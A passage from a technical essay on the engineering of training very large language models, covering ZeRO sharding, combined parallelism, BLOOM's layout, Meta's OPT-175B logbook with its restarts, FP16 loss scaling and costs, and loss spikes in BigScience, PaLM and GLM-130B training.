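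Pipelining alone could not have handled GPT-3 on V100s. One GPT-3 layer has about 1.8 billion parameters and, at 18 bytes per parameter, needs some 33 GB in training, about all the memory a V100 has. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications*, an October 2020 review of the available tools, notes that GPipe assumes a layer fits on one chip and that few examples of its use were available. A simple pipeline also can't use more chips than the model has layers.

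In 2018, Huang and colleagues showed that a transformer with 83.9 billion parameters, nearly half GPT-3's size, would fit on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. It reached that size by stacking 1,663 thin layers, but the largest model they trained had 6 billion parameters.

### Sharding

The Microsoft team began from data parallelism, which stores the same 16 bytes per parameter on every chip, so 64 chips hold 64 identical copies. Their method, ZeRO, splits a single copy across the chips in three stages.

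Stage 1 shards only the optimizer state. Each chip keeps and updates one sixty-fourth of the running averages and the master copy of the weights, then sends its updated weights to the others. This cuts memory per chip from 16 bytes per parameter to about 4. Stage 2 also shards the gradients, which reduces memory to about 2 bytes per parameter, and stage 3 also shards the weights, which reduces it to a quarter of a byte. In stage 3 no chip holds the whole model, so the chips gather each layer's weights from one another just before the layer runs. This makes communication 50 percent higher than in ordinary data parallelism.

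The May 2020 version of the work implemented stages 1 and 2. With these alone, every chip would still have needed to hold GPT-3's full 350 GB of weights, so Rajbhandari and colleagues combined them with tensor parallelism inside each server. Sixteen-way tensor parallelism would reduce GPT-3's weights to 22 GB per chip. In speed tests, the combination ran models of up to 170 billion parameters efficiently. A 100-billion-parameter model reached more than 38 trillion operations per second on each of 400 V100s, over ten times the best previous speed for that size. At that rate, the 400 chips would need about eight months for GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

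The team planned to release this code by the end of May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared. The largest model anyone had trained with ZeRO by then was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues thought that a trillion-parameter model could run on about a thousand V100s with stage 3, but that training it would take more than a year.

Narayanan and colleagues later tested how stage 3 copes with larger clusters. They timed training steps for a GPT-3-sized model with a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences, using stage 3 without any model splitting and then their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. From the speeds they estimated how long 300 billion tokens would take:

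| A100 GPUs | Stage 3 alone: trillion operations/s per GPU | Stage 3 alone: days | Combined methods: trillion operations/s per GPU | Combined methods: days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 90 | 153 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 74 | 149 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 | 141 | 23 |

With stage 3 alone, doubling the number of chips from 768 to 1,536 saved no time. Each chip had half as much text to process but still had to fetch the weights of the whole model. Most of the testers worked at Nvidia and were comparing their own software with a rival's, and they acknowledged that stage 3 might do better combined with tensor parallelism. Hugging Face wrote after BLOOM's training that stage 3 had improved dramatically and that the team might now choose it.

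### Combining the methods

Narayanan and colleagues recommended using tensor parallelism among the GPUs of one server, then adding pipeline stages on further servers until one copy of the model fits in memory, and using any remaining chips for data-parallel copies. In a test with a model of about 160 billion parameters on 64 A100s, throughput peaked when eight GPUs, the number in one server, shared each layer.

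Each copy of the GPT-3-sized model in the table occupied 96 GPUs. With eight-way tensor parallelism, that made 12 pipeline stages. A cluster of 1,536 GPUs held 16 copies, and each copy processed 96 sequences one at a time. By the bubble formula, idle time was 11/96 of working time, or about 11 percent, before interleaving reduced it. A cluster of 384 GPUs held only four copies, each processing 384 sequences, and the bubble was 3 percent. This helps explain why each GPU was faster in the smaller cluster.

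On 1,024 A100s the team measured 140 trillion operations per second from each GPU and estimated 34 days for GPT-3. The estimate uses the formula

training time ≈ 8·T·P/(n·X)

where T is the number of training tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of GPUs and X the throughput of each. The factor is 8, whereas OpenAI's own sum for GPT-3 used 6, because recomputing the activations repeats the forward pass and adds two operations per parameter and token. Throughput figures from this work therefore include repeated arithmetic. The 52 percent of peak that the team reports for its trillion-parameter model becomes about 39 percent after removing it, so a planner who assumed peak speed would be out by a factor of about 2.6 instead of two.

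Training the trillion-parameter model would take 84 days on 3,072 A100s, if 450 billion tokens were enough. Each copy of the model would span 512 GPUs, divided into 64 pipeline stages, with eight GPUs sharing each layer. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, which includes ZeRO, had already combined the same three methods for models of up to a trillion parameters, though at 36 percent of peak speed and on fewer, older chips. Narayanan and colleagues calculated that training such a model at DeepSpeed's total speed would take about 40 months.

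Part of the gain came from software optimizations. Merging small operations so that each GPU fetches data from memory less often raised throughput on the GPT-3-sized model from 113 to 135 trillion operations per second per GPU. Splitting the messages between servers over several network cards added up to 11 percent. These changes make a run faster and cheaper, but the model would have fit on the chips without them. The estimates of 34 and 84 days are projections from timed training steps, so they leave out crashes, restarts and any problems with the training loss.

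### BLOOM's layout

BLOOM was trained this way on 384 A100s, in 48 servers of eight. According to BigScience, each copy of the model took 48 GPUs and used 60 GB on each, so eight copies ran in parallel. The collaboration's paper, *BLOOM* (2024), reports that the vocabulary size had to be divisible by 4 for tensor parallelism. This suggests that four GPUs shared each layer, in which case each copy had 12 pipeline stages.

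Under that layout, a training step would have run as follows. Each copy of the model received an eighth of the batch and cut it into microbatches. The four GPUs that held the first layers each computed a share of every layer's work on a microbatch, combined their results by all-reduce within each layer, and sent the output to the next group of four. After the twelfth group computed the loss, the gradients passed back through the groups in reverse order. When all the microbatches had finished, the eight copies averaged their gradients. Each GPU then updated its own slice of the optimizer state, and the copies exchanged the new weights.

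BLOOM's engineers had to balance the pipeline by hand. The model covers 59 natural and programming languages, and its vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens made the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, larger than a transformer layer (7.2 GB against 4.9 GB). By default, the software would have overloaded the GPUs at the two ends of the pipeline while about 95 percent of the chips had memory to spare. The engineers set it to count the table as a layer at each end, which gave 72 layers, or six for each of the 12 stages.

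They used only stage 1 of ZeRO, because stage 2 would have required an extra exchange for every microbatch and the pipeline had already reduced the gradients each GPU held. By the 18-byte count, weights, gradients and sharded optimizer state come to about 27 GB per GPU, less than half the 60 GB in use. Most of the rest was presumably activations and working space, so the 40-chip minimum for a model of this size is of little practical use.

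BLOOM's fastest configuration reached 156 trillion operations per second per GPU, half the rated peak. At a typical 150 trillion, the formula from Narayanan and colleagues gives about 99 days to train on BLOOM's 350 billion tokens, assuming BigScience counted operations the same way. The actual run took about three and a half months, so the timed-step method gave a good forecast, at least for this run.

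### How large an obstacle this was

Methods for splitting a model over many chips were public by mid-2020. The GPipe paper came out in November 2018, Megatron-LM in September 2019 and the first version of the ZeRO paper in October 2019. *torchgpipe* brought pipelining to PyTorch in April 2020. Splitting a 175-billion-parameter model was already a modest obstacle for a strong team, since Microsoft had run speed tests at 170 billion parameters and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at 175 billion. A less experienced team would have had to combine tools that their makers had tried mostly on much smaller models, and would have risked losing most of the hardware's speed.

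The larger sizes matter more for Jones's forecast. Good public software for a trillion parameters arrived in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3. The trillion-parameter run that Narayanan and colleagues projected would take nearly nine times GPT-3's compute. A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have taken more than two and a half years on their 3,072 GPUs at the same speed, and finishing it in three months would have required about 33,000 GPUs. None of these teams had tested its software on close to that many GPUs.

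The splitting problem substantially weakened the claim that a hundredfold jump would come within months, but it had much less effect on the claim that the jump was affordable. Jones's higher estimate of the price of compute holds even at 39 percent of peak speed, because it assumed only 30 trillion operations per second from a V100, and Microsoft's tests exceeded that. His lower estimate of $25 fails because it depended on the chip's rated peak speed.

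By 2022 engineers had trained models with about three times GPT-3's parameters. The Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed teams had trained Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, and Google had trained PaLM, with 540 billion according to *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Narayanan and colleagues had timed a model of almost exactly Megatron-Turing's size in April 2021. The Megatron-Turing and PaLM runs confirm that experienced teams could use the methods in full training, though for an increase in size far smaller than a hundredfold.

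Open software had not made the work routine for newcomers. BigScience used the joint Megatron-DeepSpeed code, but Hugging Face still assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the project. DeepSpeed's developers spent many weeks on its needs, and the PyTorch team fixed bugs for it. Hugging Face named six outsiders, including Narayanan, Rajbhandari and Rasley, as the project's engineering foundation over 14 months. BigScience therefore had help from people who wrote the main papers, which most organisations could not expect.

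Some bugs also did not show up in tests on a few servers. When the team first ran on all 48 servers, the software hung until the engineers changed how it launched work on the GPUs and divided the optimizer's parameters into smaller groups. Hugging Face called the two months before the launch the most difficult part, because the team got access to the A100s late and was still debugging a newly written optimizer. Meta's engineers also ran into a tensor-parallelism bug while working on OPT-175B.

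Newcomers could also make mistakes in things other than splitting. A BigScience launch script for an earlier trial spreads a 104-billion-parameter model over 512 V100s. The model fit on the chips and ran, but its loss kept diverging.

This record supports the filter view. BigScience used public code, a donated supercomputer and expert help to complete a model of GPT-3's size about two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The record does not show how long a team without that help would have taken.

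### What later teams kept

The basic methods are still in use. Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. They reached 55.2 percent of peak computing speed, 1.34 times what Megatron-LM achieved. They also used sequence parallelism, which splits the few operations that tensor parallelism does not, and let chips compute while data are in transit. Stage 2 of ZeRO, which BLOOM's engineers had avoided, had become common by then.

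Ordinary users can now do much of this by changing a setting. Researchers following the Megatron-DeepSpeed instructions from ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, turn on two-way tensor parallelism by typing TP=2. Single-GPU systems such as *MegaTrain* (2026) don't split the model across chips, but they are too slow for very large runs.

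## What Meta's OPT-175B logbook records

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released OPT-175B in May 2022. The model has as many parameters as GPT-3, and Meta published it with the 114-page logbook its engineers kept during training. Companies rarely release such logs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers leave mid-run changes to settings out of their papers because they lack the resources to test each change separately. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI explained that it was releasing all its development notes in line with guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and NIST, the American standards agency.

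### The plan

Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, described the run at a machine learning workshop in December 2022. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial notes on her talk. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 A100 GPUs for three months. They calculated that training would take about 33 days without interruption, which left roughly two months to design and tune the model.

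The OPT paper credits five engineers with the training infrastructure and the first experiments, but it has 19 authors and thanks nine other people for resolving infrastructure problems. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes the log as a record of months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

Teague's notes give the training budget as "300M" tokens, which must be a slip for 300 billion. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 2 million tokens and raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps. A run of 300 million tokens would have ended after 150 steps, long before this warmup finished. Their schedule lowered the rate over 300 billion tokens. The training text held only about 180 billion tokens, so the run must have repeated much of it.

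The 33-day estimate also fits 300 billion tokens. The formula from Narayanan and colleagues counts eight operations per parameter and token, including the recomputation of activations, so the run needed

8 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A thousand GPUs would finish that in 33 days at 147 trillion operations per second each, the best speed that Meta reached.

To reach this speed, the engineers split each layer over several GPUs with Nvidia's Megatron-LM code. They spread the weights, gradients and optimizer state with FSDP (fully sharded data parallel), which works much like the third stage of ZeRO, and did not use pipeline parallelism. Narayanan and colleagues had found stage 3 slow on its own but suggested that it might do better combined with tensor parallelism, and Meta's result on 992 GPUs supports this. Meta AI reported a speed about 17 percent above published figures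 for similar hardware, but it is only 5 percent above the 140 trillion floating-point operations per second per GPU that Narayanan and colleagues had measured on 1,024 A100s.

### A month of false starts

The engineers first trained smaller models to test their code and data. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes that quotes the logbook, calls these "kitchen-sink" runs and says they exposed serious problems in the dataset. The Pile, a public collection of text, was full of duplicates. Some parts of it also made the gradients of a 1.3-billion-parameter model jump, so the team dropped those parts.

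The engineers made about ten false starts in the first month at full size. According to Teague, they began with settings from their laboratory's earlier work. They reduced weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, moved towards the settings published for GPT-3, and adjusted the clipping threshold. They often then went back to an earlier configuration.

Some of this effort was wasted because the tensor-parallelism code had a bug. When software combines the chips' partial results incorrectly, the run may not crash but only show a worse loss, which an engineer can easily blame on the learning rate. Comparisons made before the team found the bug were therefore unreliable. As a quick check, the course notes recommend computing the same small example in two equivalent ways and confirming that the answers agree.

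In the abstract for a later seminar, Zhang admits that the team's experimentation will look "rather haphazard" because there was too little compute time to test every choice (circulated by Fu, 2023, in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). Teague reports that the engineers settled most questions by debating them among themselves.

### Run 11 and run 12

Run 11 combined the team's best guesses and was the first attempt at a full training run. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website about large computer systems, dates the start of training to 5 November 2021. The engineers stopped and restarted run 11 several times. They lowered the clipping threshold, tried an equation from the literature hoping to improve stability, and replaced the model's activation function. They also learned to keep a few spare GPUs to replace failing ones. These spares may explain why sources disagree on whether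 the run used 992 GPUs or 1,024, a difference of four eight-GPU servers.

The engineers abandoned run 11 after watching the loss and other measurements, and started run 12, whose continuations produced the finished model. Run 12 also became unstable, and the engineers restarted it from checkpoints many times with different settings. One entry quoted in the course notes reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". If the engineers numbered the stretches of run 12 in order, they had reached at least the fifty-second.

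Many interruptions were unrelated to the model. Other entries record that a node failed at about step 1,950 and that two nodes were replaced through the cloud provider's control panel. The provider was Microsoft, judging by the tool names in Meta's notes. A reader in a Hacker News discussion started by nharada quoted an entry reporting that the provider accidentally "deleted our entire cluster" while trying to add spare machines.

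Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures over two months. Each time, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the suspect servers and resumed from the last checkpoint. They also replaced more than 100 servers. The team estimated another 70 or more automatic restarts by subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of replaced servers. This assumes about one replaced server per restart, so the true number would be lower if the engineers often removed several at once. The 992 GPUs fill 124 servers at eight GPUs each, so the team made nearly as many replacements as the cluster had servers, though it may have replaced some more than once.

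The restarts also came in clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, counts over 40 interruptions in one two-week period of the logbook, or about three a day. The OPT paper's estimate of about 105 restarts averages fewer than two a day over the whole run.

Training ended on 6 January 2022, about three months after the project began.

### The loss scale and 16-bit numbers

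One of the best warnings of trouble was a number called the loss scale, which exists because chips do most training arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. A floating-point number stores a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that sets its precision. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, a reader's notes on the project, gives the number of bits for each format; the largest values follow from them:

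| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

FP16, the format OPT-175B used, has a narrow range. A value above 65,504 becomes infinity (overflow), and a value much below 0.00000006 becomes zero (underflow). Gradients are usually small, so underflow is the more common danger. A gradient of 0.00000001 would become zero, and its parameter would stop updating.

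Loss scaling prevents this. The software multiplies the loss by a large number S before the backward pass, which also multiplies every gradient by S because gradients are proportional to the loss. With S = 65,536, the vanishing gradient becomes about 0.0007, which FP16 stores easily. The software then divides the gradients by S before clipping them and updating the parameters.

If S is too large, the bigger gradients overflow, so the software adjusts S during training. Typically, when it finds an infinite gradient, it skips that update and halves S. After a long series of steps without overflow, it doubles S. A few skipped updates are normal.

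But when S keeps halving, something is wrong with the model. Sixteen halvings take S from 65,536 to 1, at which point the software no longer enlarges the gradients. If they still overflow, either a single gradient entry exceeds 65,504, even though the run's clipping threshold for the whole gradient was at most 1.0, or a number in the forward pass has already become infinite. Lowering S cannot fix the second problem, because the software applies S only after the forward pass. Unless a later batch avoids the overflow, the software keeps skipping updates and lowering S towards zero, and nearly a thousand GPUs run without training the model.

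Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the loss scale S also tended to crash to zero and the activations of the last layer grew sharply. They therefore looked for a restart checkpoint at which S was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. The correlation does not show which of these changes came first.

The team also guarded against overflow when averaging gradients over N groups of chips. Dividing by N before adding makes each number very small, and dividing afterwards risks a sum too large for the number format. The engineers instead divided by the square root of N before adding and again afterwards.

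BF16 would have removed most of this trouble. It covers the same range as FP32 with less precision, so it normally needs no loss scaling. The A100 supports it, but the older V100 does not. According to Teague, Zhang called the failure to use it an oversight and said the team had been surprised by how much the best settings differed between the two chips. BF16 would not necessarily have prevented the divergences, since activations that grow without limit ruin a model in any format. But it would have left more room before they overflowed and removed one cause of skipped updates from the investigation.

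### What the engineers changed during the run

When training diverged, the team's main remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint and resume with a lower learning rate, which discarded steps and slowed later learning. Teague's notes do not give the number of steps lost. OPT-175B had a peak learning rate of 0.00012, twice the 0.00006 OpenAI used for GPT-3, although Zhang and colleagues otherwise largely followed OpenAI's settings to reduce the risk of instability. Its batches were also smaller, at 2 million tokens against 3.2 million, which makes gradients noisier. These choices probably left less margin for error than OpenAI had, but without a second run nobody can tell how much they contributed to the divergences.

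Early in training, the engineers also cut the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. Suppose the gradient normally has a length of 0.2 and an unusual batch produces one of length 3. A threshold of 1.0 would clip it to five times the normal length, while 0.3 would clip it to one and a half times. Ordinary steps change little, because their gradients fall below both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues say the change helped with stability.

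The engineers switched from AdamW, a version of Adam, to SGD (stochastic gradient descent), but progress quickly levelled off and they switched back. SGD was reasonable to try because it lacks Adam's running averages, which can make the update large for a parameter whose gradients have been tiny. Progress may have levelled off because SGD applies one learning rate to parameters whose gradients may differ in size by orders of magnitude, and a rate small enough for the largest gradients hardly moves the rest.

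Resetting the loss scale S helped the run recover from some divergences but not others, and the mechanism above may explain why. If a few bad batches have driven S down, small gradients keep underflowing to zero until enough clean steps raise S again, and a reset restores those gradients at once. If the model's own activations are overflowing, S falls again soon after the reset.

The team also moved to a newer version of Megatron mid-run. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced pressure on the activations and raised throughput.

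Earlier, around run 11, Meta changed the activation function, which is applied between a layer's two matrix multiplications. It replaced GeLU, the smooth curve that GPT-style models usually used, with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Lessons from OPT logbook* says Meta switched because the team could not get swish, a function similar to GeLU, to work well with mixed precision. ReLU involves no arithmetic that can overflow. One common approximation of GeLU cubes its input, and in FP16 the cube of any number above about 40 is infinite.

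Some problems did not grow steadily with model size. Teague reports that the team's 66-billion-parameter model needed several restarts and was even less stable than the 175-billion one, although the paper lists a lower peak learning rate for the smaller model. This slightly supports Gwern's claim that larger networks train more stably, but it is one comparison between two troubled runs. The 175-billion model also diverged repeatedly, which would be unexpected if the claim were right. Other laboratories saw similar instabilities, and their records give more detail about the causes.

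### The lost time and its price

The total compute, which *OPT-175B* takes from Meta's final update, was 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At the reported speed, the training should have taken

4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

The period from 5 November to 6 January is 63 days, counting both ends, but Zhang has given the length of the run as 56 days. Counting back 56 days from 6 January gives 11 November, so she may have left out run 11. On either count, the cluster did useful work for only a little over half the time. Lockwood's page gives the share as between 51.7 and 58.9 percent.

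Two other estimates disagree with this and with each other. Bauer, Bode and colleagues, in slides on GPU errors, say that the run took 54 days and that Meta spent 18 of them, a third, on errors. That leaves 36 productive days, close to the calculated 34. The 2024 survey puts the waste at 56 percent of the total time. If it means a run of about 56 days, only 25 were productive, which is how long 992 GPUs at 147 trillion operations per second each would need for GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The survey's figure therefore probably leaves out the recomputation of activations, which Meta's total appears to include. If so, 56 percent is too high.

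The logbook has a price for wasted time. The course notes quote an entry saying that "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour", which makes $60,000 a day. Applied to each estimate, with 34 productive days in the first two rows, it gives:

| Estimate | Days elapsed | Days lost | Share lost | Price at $2,500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | 63 | 29 | 46% | $1.7 million |
| Zhang's count | 56 | 22 | 39% | $1.3 million |
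| Bauer and colleagues | 54 | 18 | 33% | $1.1 million |
| 2024 survey, assuming 56 days | 56 | 31 | 56% | $1.9 million |

These prices are rough. The cluster was idle for only part of the lost time. It also spent many hours calculating steps that the engineers later discarded, and although those hours cost as much to rent, the team learned something from some of them. The calculation also assumes that the run sustained 147 trillion operations per second per GPU, which Zhang and colleagues report as its peak. If the average speed was lower, the useful work took longer than 34 days and the gap is smaller than calculated.

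The hourly rate is uncertain too. A rate of $2,500 per hour for 1,024 GPUs is about $2.44 per GPU-hour, but *Lessons from OPT logbook* cites a cloud company that charged $1.10. At the lower price, the 29 lost days would cost about $0.8 million. None of these figures includes salaries.

At $60,000 a day, three months of the whole cluster would have cost about $5.4 million, including both the false starts and the final run. Jones gave a figure of $5 million for GPT-3's compute alone. Zhang and colleagues report a similar overhead for carbon emissions. They estimate 75 tons for the final run, a seventh of the figure usually given for GPT-3, and say in a footnote that ablations (test runs that change one setting at a time), baselines and downtime roughly double that total.

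The lost time multiplies the price of a run in Jones's affordability claim by about 1.6 to 1.9. His higher estimate for a run a thousand times GPT-3's size was $3.6 billion, which would rise to between $6 billion and $7 billion. That is still only about a sixth of what one large technology company spent in 2020. The multiplier could be larger on clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, where more machines fail each day.

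### Whether the result equalled GPT-3

Meta aimed to match GPT-3, so finishing with a much weaker model would have been a partial failure. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 language tasks, using the prompts from OpenAI's paper. Without worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, scores varied erratically with model size in both model families, which the team attributed to small test sets.

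With one or more examples in the prompt, the comparison is less clear. The paper's text says that OPT and GPT-3 performed similarly on average, but the chart caption says that OPT lagged behind. The testing method also adds uncertainty. The team could not reproduce OpenAI's published results on MultiRC, a reading task, even when it ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. It left MultiRC out of the averages, along with a task on which OPT always won.

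In tests, OPT-175B was much better than GPT-3 at identifying hate speech, but it also produced toxic text more often. Zhang and colleagues attributed the toxic text to the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training data. They found that the model responded badly to direct instructions and tended to repeat itself, and they called the technology premature for commercial use.

Practitioners often complained about OPT afterwards, and one researcher who had counted it as a successful replication of GPT-3 later said this was probably a mistake. These complaints are anecdotal, and some users may have been comparing OPT with later versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, which Meta had not done with OPT. Even so, matching GPT-3's performance in actual use is harder than matching its average benchmark scores, and OPT probably performed somewhat worse in use.

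Training difficulties may have contributed to OPT-175B's shortfall against GPT-3. Meta excluded parts of the Pile partly because they made gradients jump, which left the training text less varied. Zhang and colleagues suspect that better and more varied text explains most of the advantage of Google's larger PaLM over other models. Repeated cuts to the learning rate also clearly affected OPT's prediction error, but there was no undisturbed run for comparison. A laboratory can use as much compute as GPT-3 took and still produce a less capable model, which weakens the assumption that a given amount of compute yields a given level of ability.

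### Two readings of the same record

The logbook can serve as evidence that large training runs were hard. Meta is among the richest technology companies, and its engineers used public code on the best GPUs Nvidia then sold. They still needed about ten false starts and over 100 restarts, and about two fifths of the run was unproductive. A Hacker News commenter concluded that a well-resourced team could not fully use its compute until more than half of the project's time had passed.

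According to Teague, Zhang said that the hardest problems came from scale and that many were hard to reproduce on smaller systems. The listed topics of her talk at @Scale, an engineering conference series, include the limits of transferring results from small experiments. This supports the learning argument, since a team that cannot find such problems on smaller systems has to learn during the expensive run.

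The OPT-175B run also counts against the strong claim that a laboratory must master each size of model before it can attempt the next. Five engineers with some help finished the model in three months, at a compute cost of perhaps $5 million, on their laboratory's first attempt at this size. Before OPT, Meta AI had released dense models, which use every parameter on every word, of up to 13 billion parameters. It had also released sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, of up to 1.1 trillion. The team therefore increased the size of its dense models thirteenfold in one step. It trained the 66-billion-parameter model alongside the large one, not as a stepping stone.

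Several of the losses also came from mistakes that would not recur. The team could have caught the tensor-parallelism bug with a small test and could have chosen BF16. Meta's later record suggests that much of the waste was avoidable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports more than 90 percent effective training time on 16,000 GPUs, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95 to 97 percent for a run on 32,000. At 90 percent effective training time, OPT-175B would have finished in about 38 days.

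The second reading is stronger on affordability and also fits the timing fairly well. The failures added three or four weeks to a three-month project, so they cannot account for most of the 23 months between GPT-3's announcement and OPT's release. Part of that interval, though, may have gone into building the software and experience that the five engineers started with.

The logbook's evidence of difficulty has more force against the claim that many organisations could train such models. Meta had engineers who could diagnose a diverging run at any hour, a cloud provider that replaced dozens of broken machines, and enough money to lose a month of a thousand GPUs. Few organisations had all of these in 2021. If engineering difficulty filtered out organisations, a newcomer's first run should also have gone clearly worse than its later ones, as Meta's did, and worse than an experienced laboratory's.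 The second prediction cannot be checked here because OpenAI never published a comparable log for GPT-3. Published records also lean towards success, since a company whose run never converged has little reason to describe it.

Meta's release of the log in May 2022 made the work easier for later teams, who could read which settings had failed at 175 billion parameters without paying $60,000 a day to find out. nharada called the log "the true secret sauce", meaning the tricks that laboratories use to train such models but seldom publish.

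## Loss spikes and divergence in other large runs

Three other teams that trained models of more than 100 billion parameters in 2021 and 2022 recorded loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. BigScience ran trials at 104 billion parameters before it built BLOOM, Google trained PaLM at 540 billion, and a group from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu.AI trained GLM-130B. Some spikes subside on their own, while others lead to the kind of divergence that interrupted OPT-175B's training.

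If instability was a barrier that grew with scale, a remedy that worked at one size would fail at the next, and each larger model would need a new round of expensive failures. If it was a set of separate faults, engineers could find and fix each one, and the fixes would keep working as models grew.

### BigScience's trials at 104 billion parameters

BigScience's trial model could not get past its first few thousand steps. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of an online engineering guide by Stas Bekman, who worked on the trials, traces this to the initial weights. Before training begins, software fills the model's matrices with random numbers centred on zero. Nvidia's Megatron-LM code gave them a standard deviation of 0.02 by default. BigScience replaced that with

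σ = √(2/(5h))

where h is the width of the model, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For h = 11,600 this gives about 0.006.

A short calculation suggests that the default failed because it used the same σ at every width. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of h numbers, each of typical size 1, by a matrix whose entries have typical size σ. Each output is a sum of h random terms, so its typical size is σ√h. With the default σ of 0.02, that is 0.63 at a width of 1,000 and 2.15 at a width of 11,600, so the wider layer more than doubles the signal instead of shrinking it. The formula, which takes one line of code, keeps the result at 0.63 for any width, and at a width of 1,000 it gives a σ of exactly 0.02. The default was therefore harmless in small models, and tests on them would not have exposed the fault.

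BigScience also normalised the embeddings, rescaling the numbers for each token to a standard size before they enter the first layer. This helped with spikes from which training otherwise did not recover. It also halved the learning rate from 0.00006, GPT-3's value, to 0.00003. Experiment 11, the run that used the lower rate, still had a huge spike at about step 11,500 and took some 2,000 steps to return to its earlier loss. Most runs that spiked never recovered, and in others the loss drifted upwards without any spike.

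As an emergency measure, the team restarted from the last checkpoint before the trouble and skipped the data the model was training on at the time. It also tried changing the random seed, but the problem usually moved to another point in the run, which suggests that the skipped text was rarely the only cause.

The BigScience team spent at least three and a half weeks on unstable runs. Its public archive of the trials, *tr8-104B-logs* (2021), was already receiving files on 28 September 2021, and BigScience's timestamps for experiment 11 run from 18 to 22 October. Some of that time may not have delayed the project, because the A100 GPUs for the final model arrived late anyway.

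BLOOM itself trained without stability problems, according to Bekman. By then the engineers were using an even smaller initial value, √(1/(3h)), or 0.00482 for BLOOM's width of 14,336. Bekman calls this one of the crucial reasons for the smooth run but surely not the only one. The *BLOOM* paper instead attributes the earlier divergences to FP16, the narrow 16-bit format that also caused problems for Meta, and reports that switching to BF16 solved the problem. BigScience changed the initial weights, the embeddings and the number format between its failed trials and its successful run, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

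### PaLM and GLM-130B

According to Teague's notes on a talk by Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led PaLM's training, loss spikes appeared to occur with particular batches of text. After a spike, Google's team restarted the run from before it and skipped a few batches. The software could replay a stretch of training exactly, so the team could check that skipping had worked. Weight decay also helped.

Accounts of the number of spikes differ. Bekman describes dozens at irregular intervals, while *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, reports roughly 20 and says the team went back about 100 steps each time. Twenty such rollbacks would lose about 2,000 steps, or around 2 percent of a run as long as GPT-3's (about 94,000 steps). Even 50 would lose only about 5 percent.

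GLM-130B had a much harder start. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report more than 30 failed preliminary trials at this scale and months spent on loss spikes. They had chosen FP16 because BF16 used about 15 percent more memory in their tests and did not run on V100s. The spikes became more frequent as training went on. Some disappeared by themselves, but others began with a sharp rise in the gradient norm and ended with the loss becoming NaN (not a number).

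The team found two problems that grew with model size. In deep layers, the values that pass from layer to layer became extremely large, and the scores inside the attention mechanism exceeded the range of FP16. Three standard ways of placing the normalisation steps failed to stabilise the model. A fourth, DeepNorm, worked. Each layer computes

output = LayerNorm(α·x + f(x)), with α = √(2N)

where x is the layer's input, f(x) is what the layer adds to it and N is the number of layers. GLM-130B has 70 layers, so α is about 11.8. The team also shrank some of the initial weights by the same factor. Each layer therefore changes its input only slightly at the start of training.

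Training usually collapsed a few steps after a jump in the gradient, and the jump usually came from the embedding table. Early in training, that table's gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than any other layer's. Zeng and colleagues kept the embedding values unchanged but scaled their gradient down to a tenth, which removed most of the spikes. The final run still diverged three times late in training, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped.

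That run lasted 59 days, from 6 May to 3 July 2022, on 768 A100s. At the speed the team reports, 32.5 percent of peak without counting repeated arithmetic, 400 billion tokens would take about 46 days. If the cluster held that speed while it was working, everything that went wrong, including many hardware failures, took up at most about 13 days. Meta lost a third or more of its run. Most of the delay that instability caused the GLM team therefore came before the final run started.

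### How a healthy run goes wrong

Researchers have since described several mechanisms behind these failures, and more than one can operate in the same run.

One is the growth of attention logits. For each token, an attention head compares a list of numbers called the query, q, with the keys, k, of the tokens it can see:

z = (q · k)/√d

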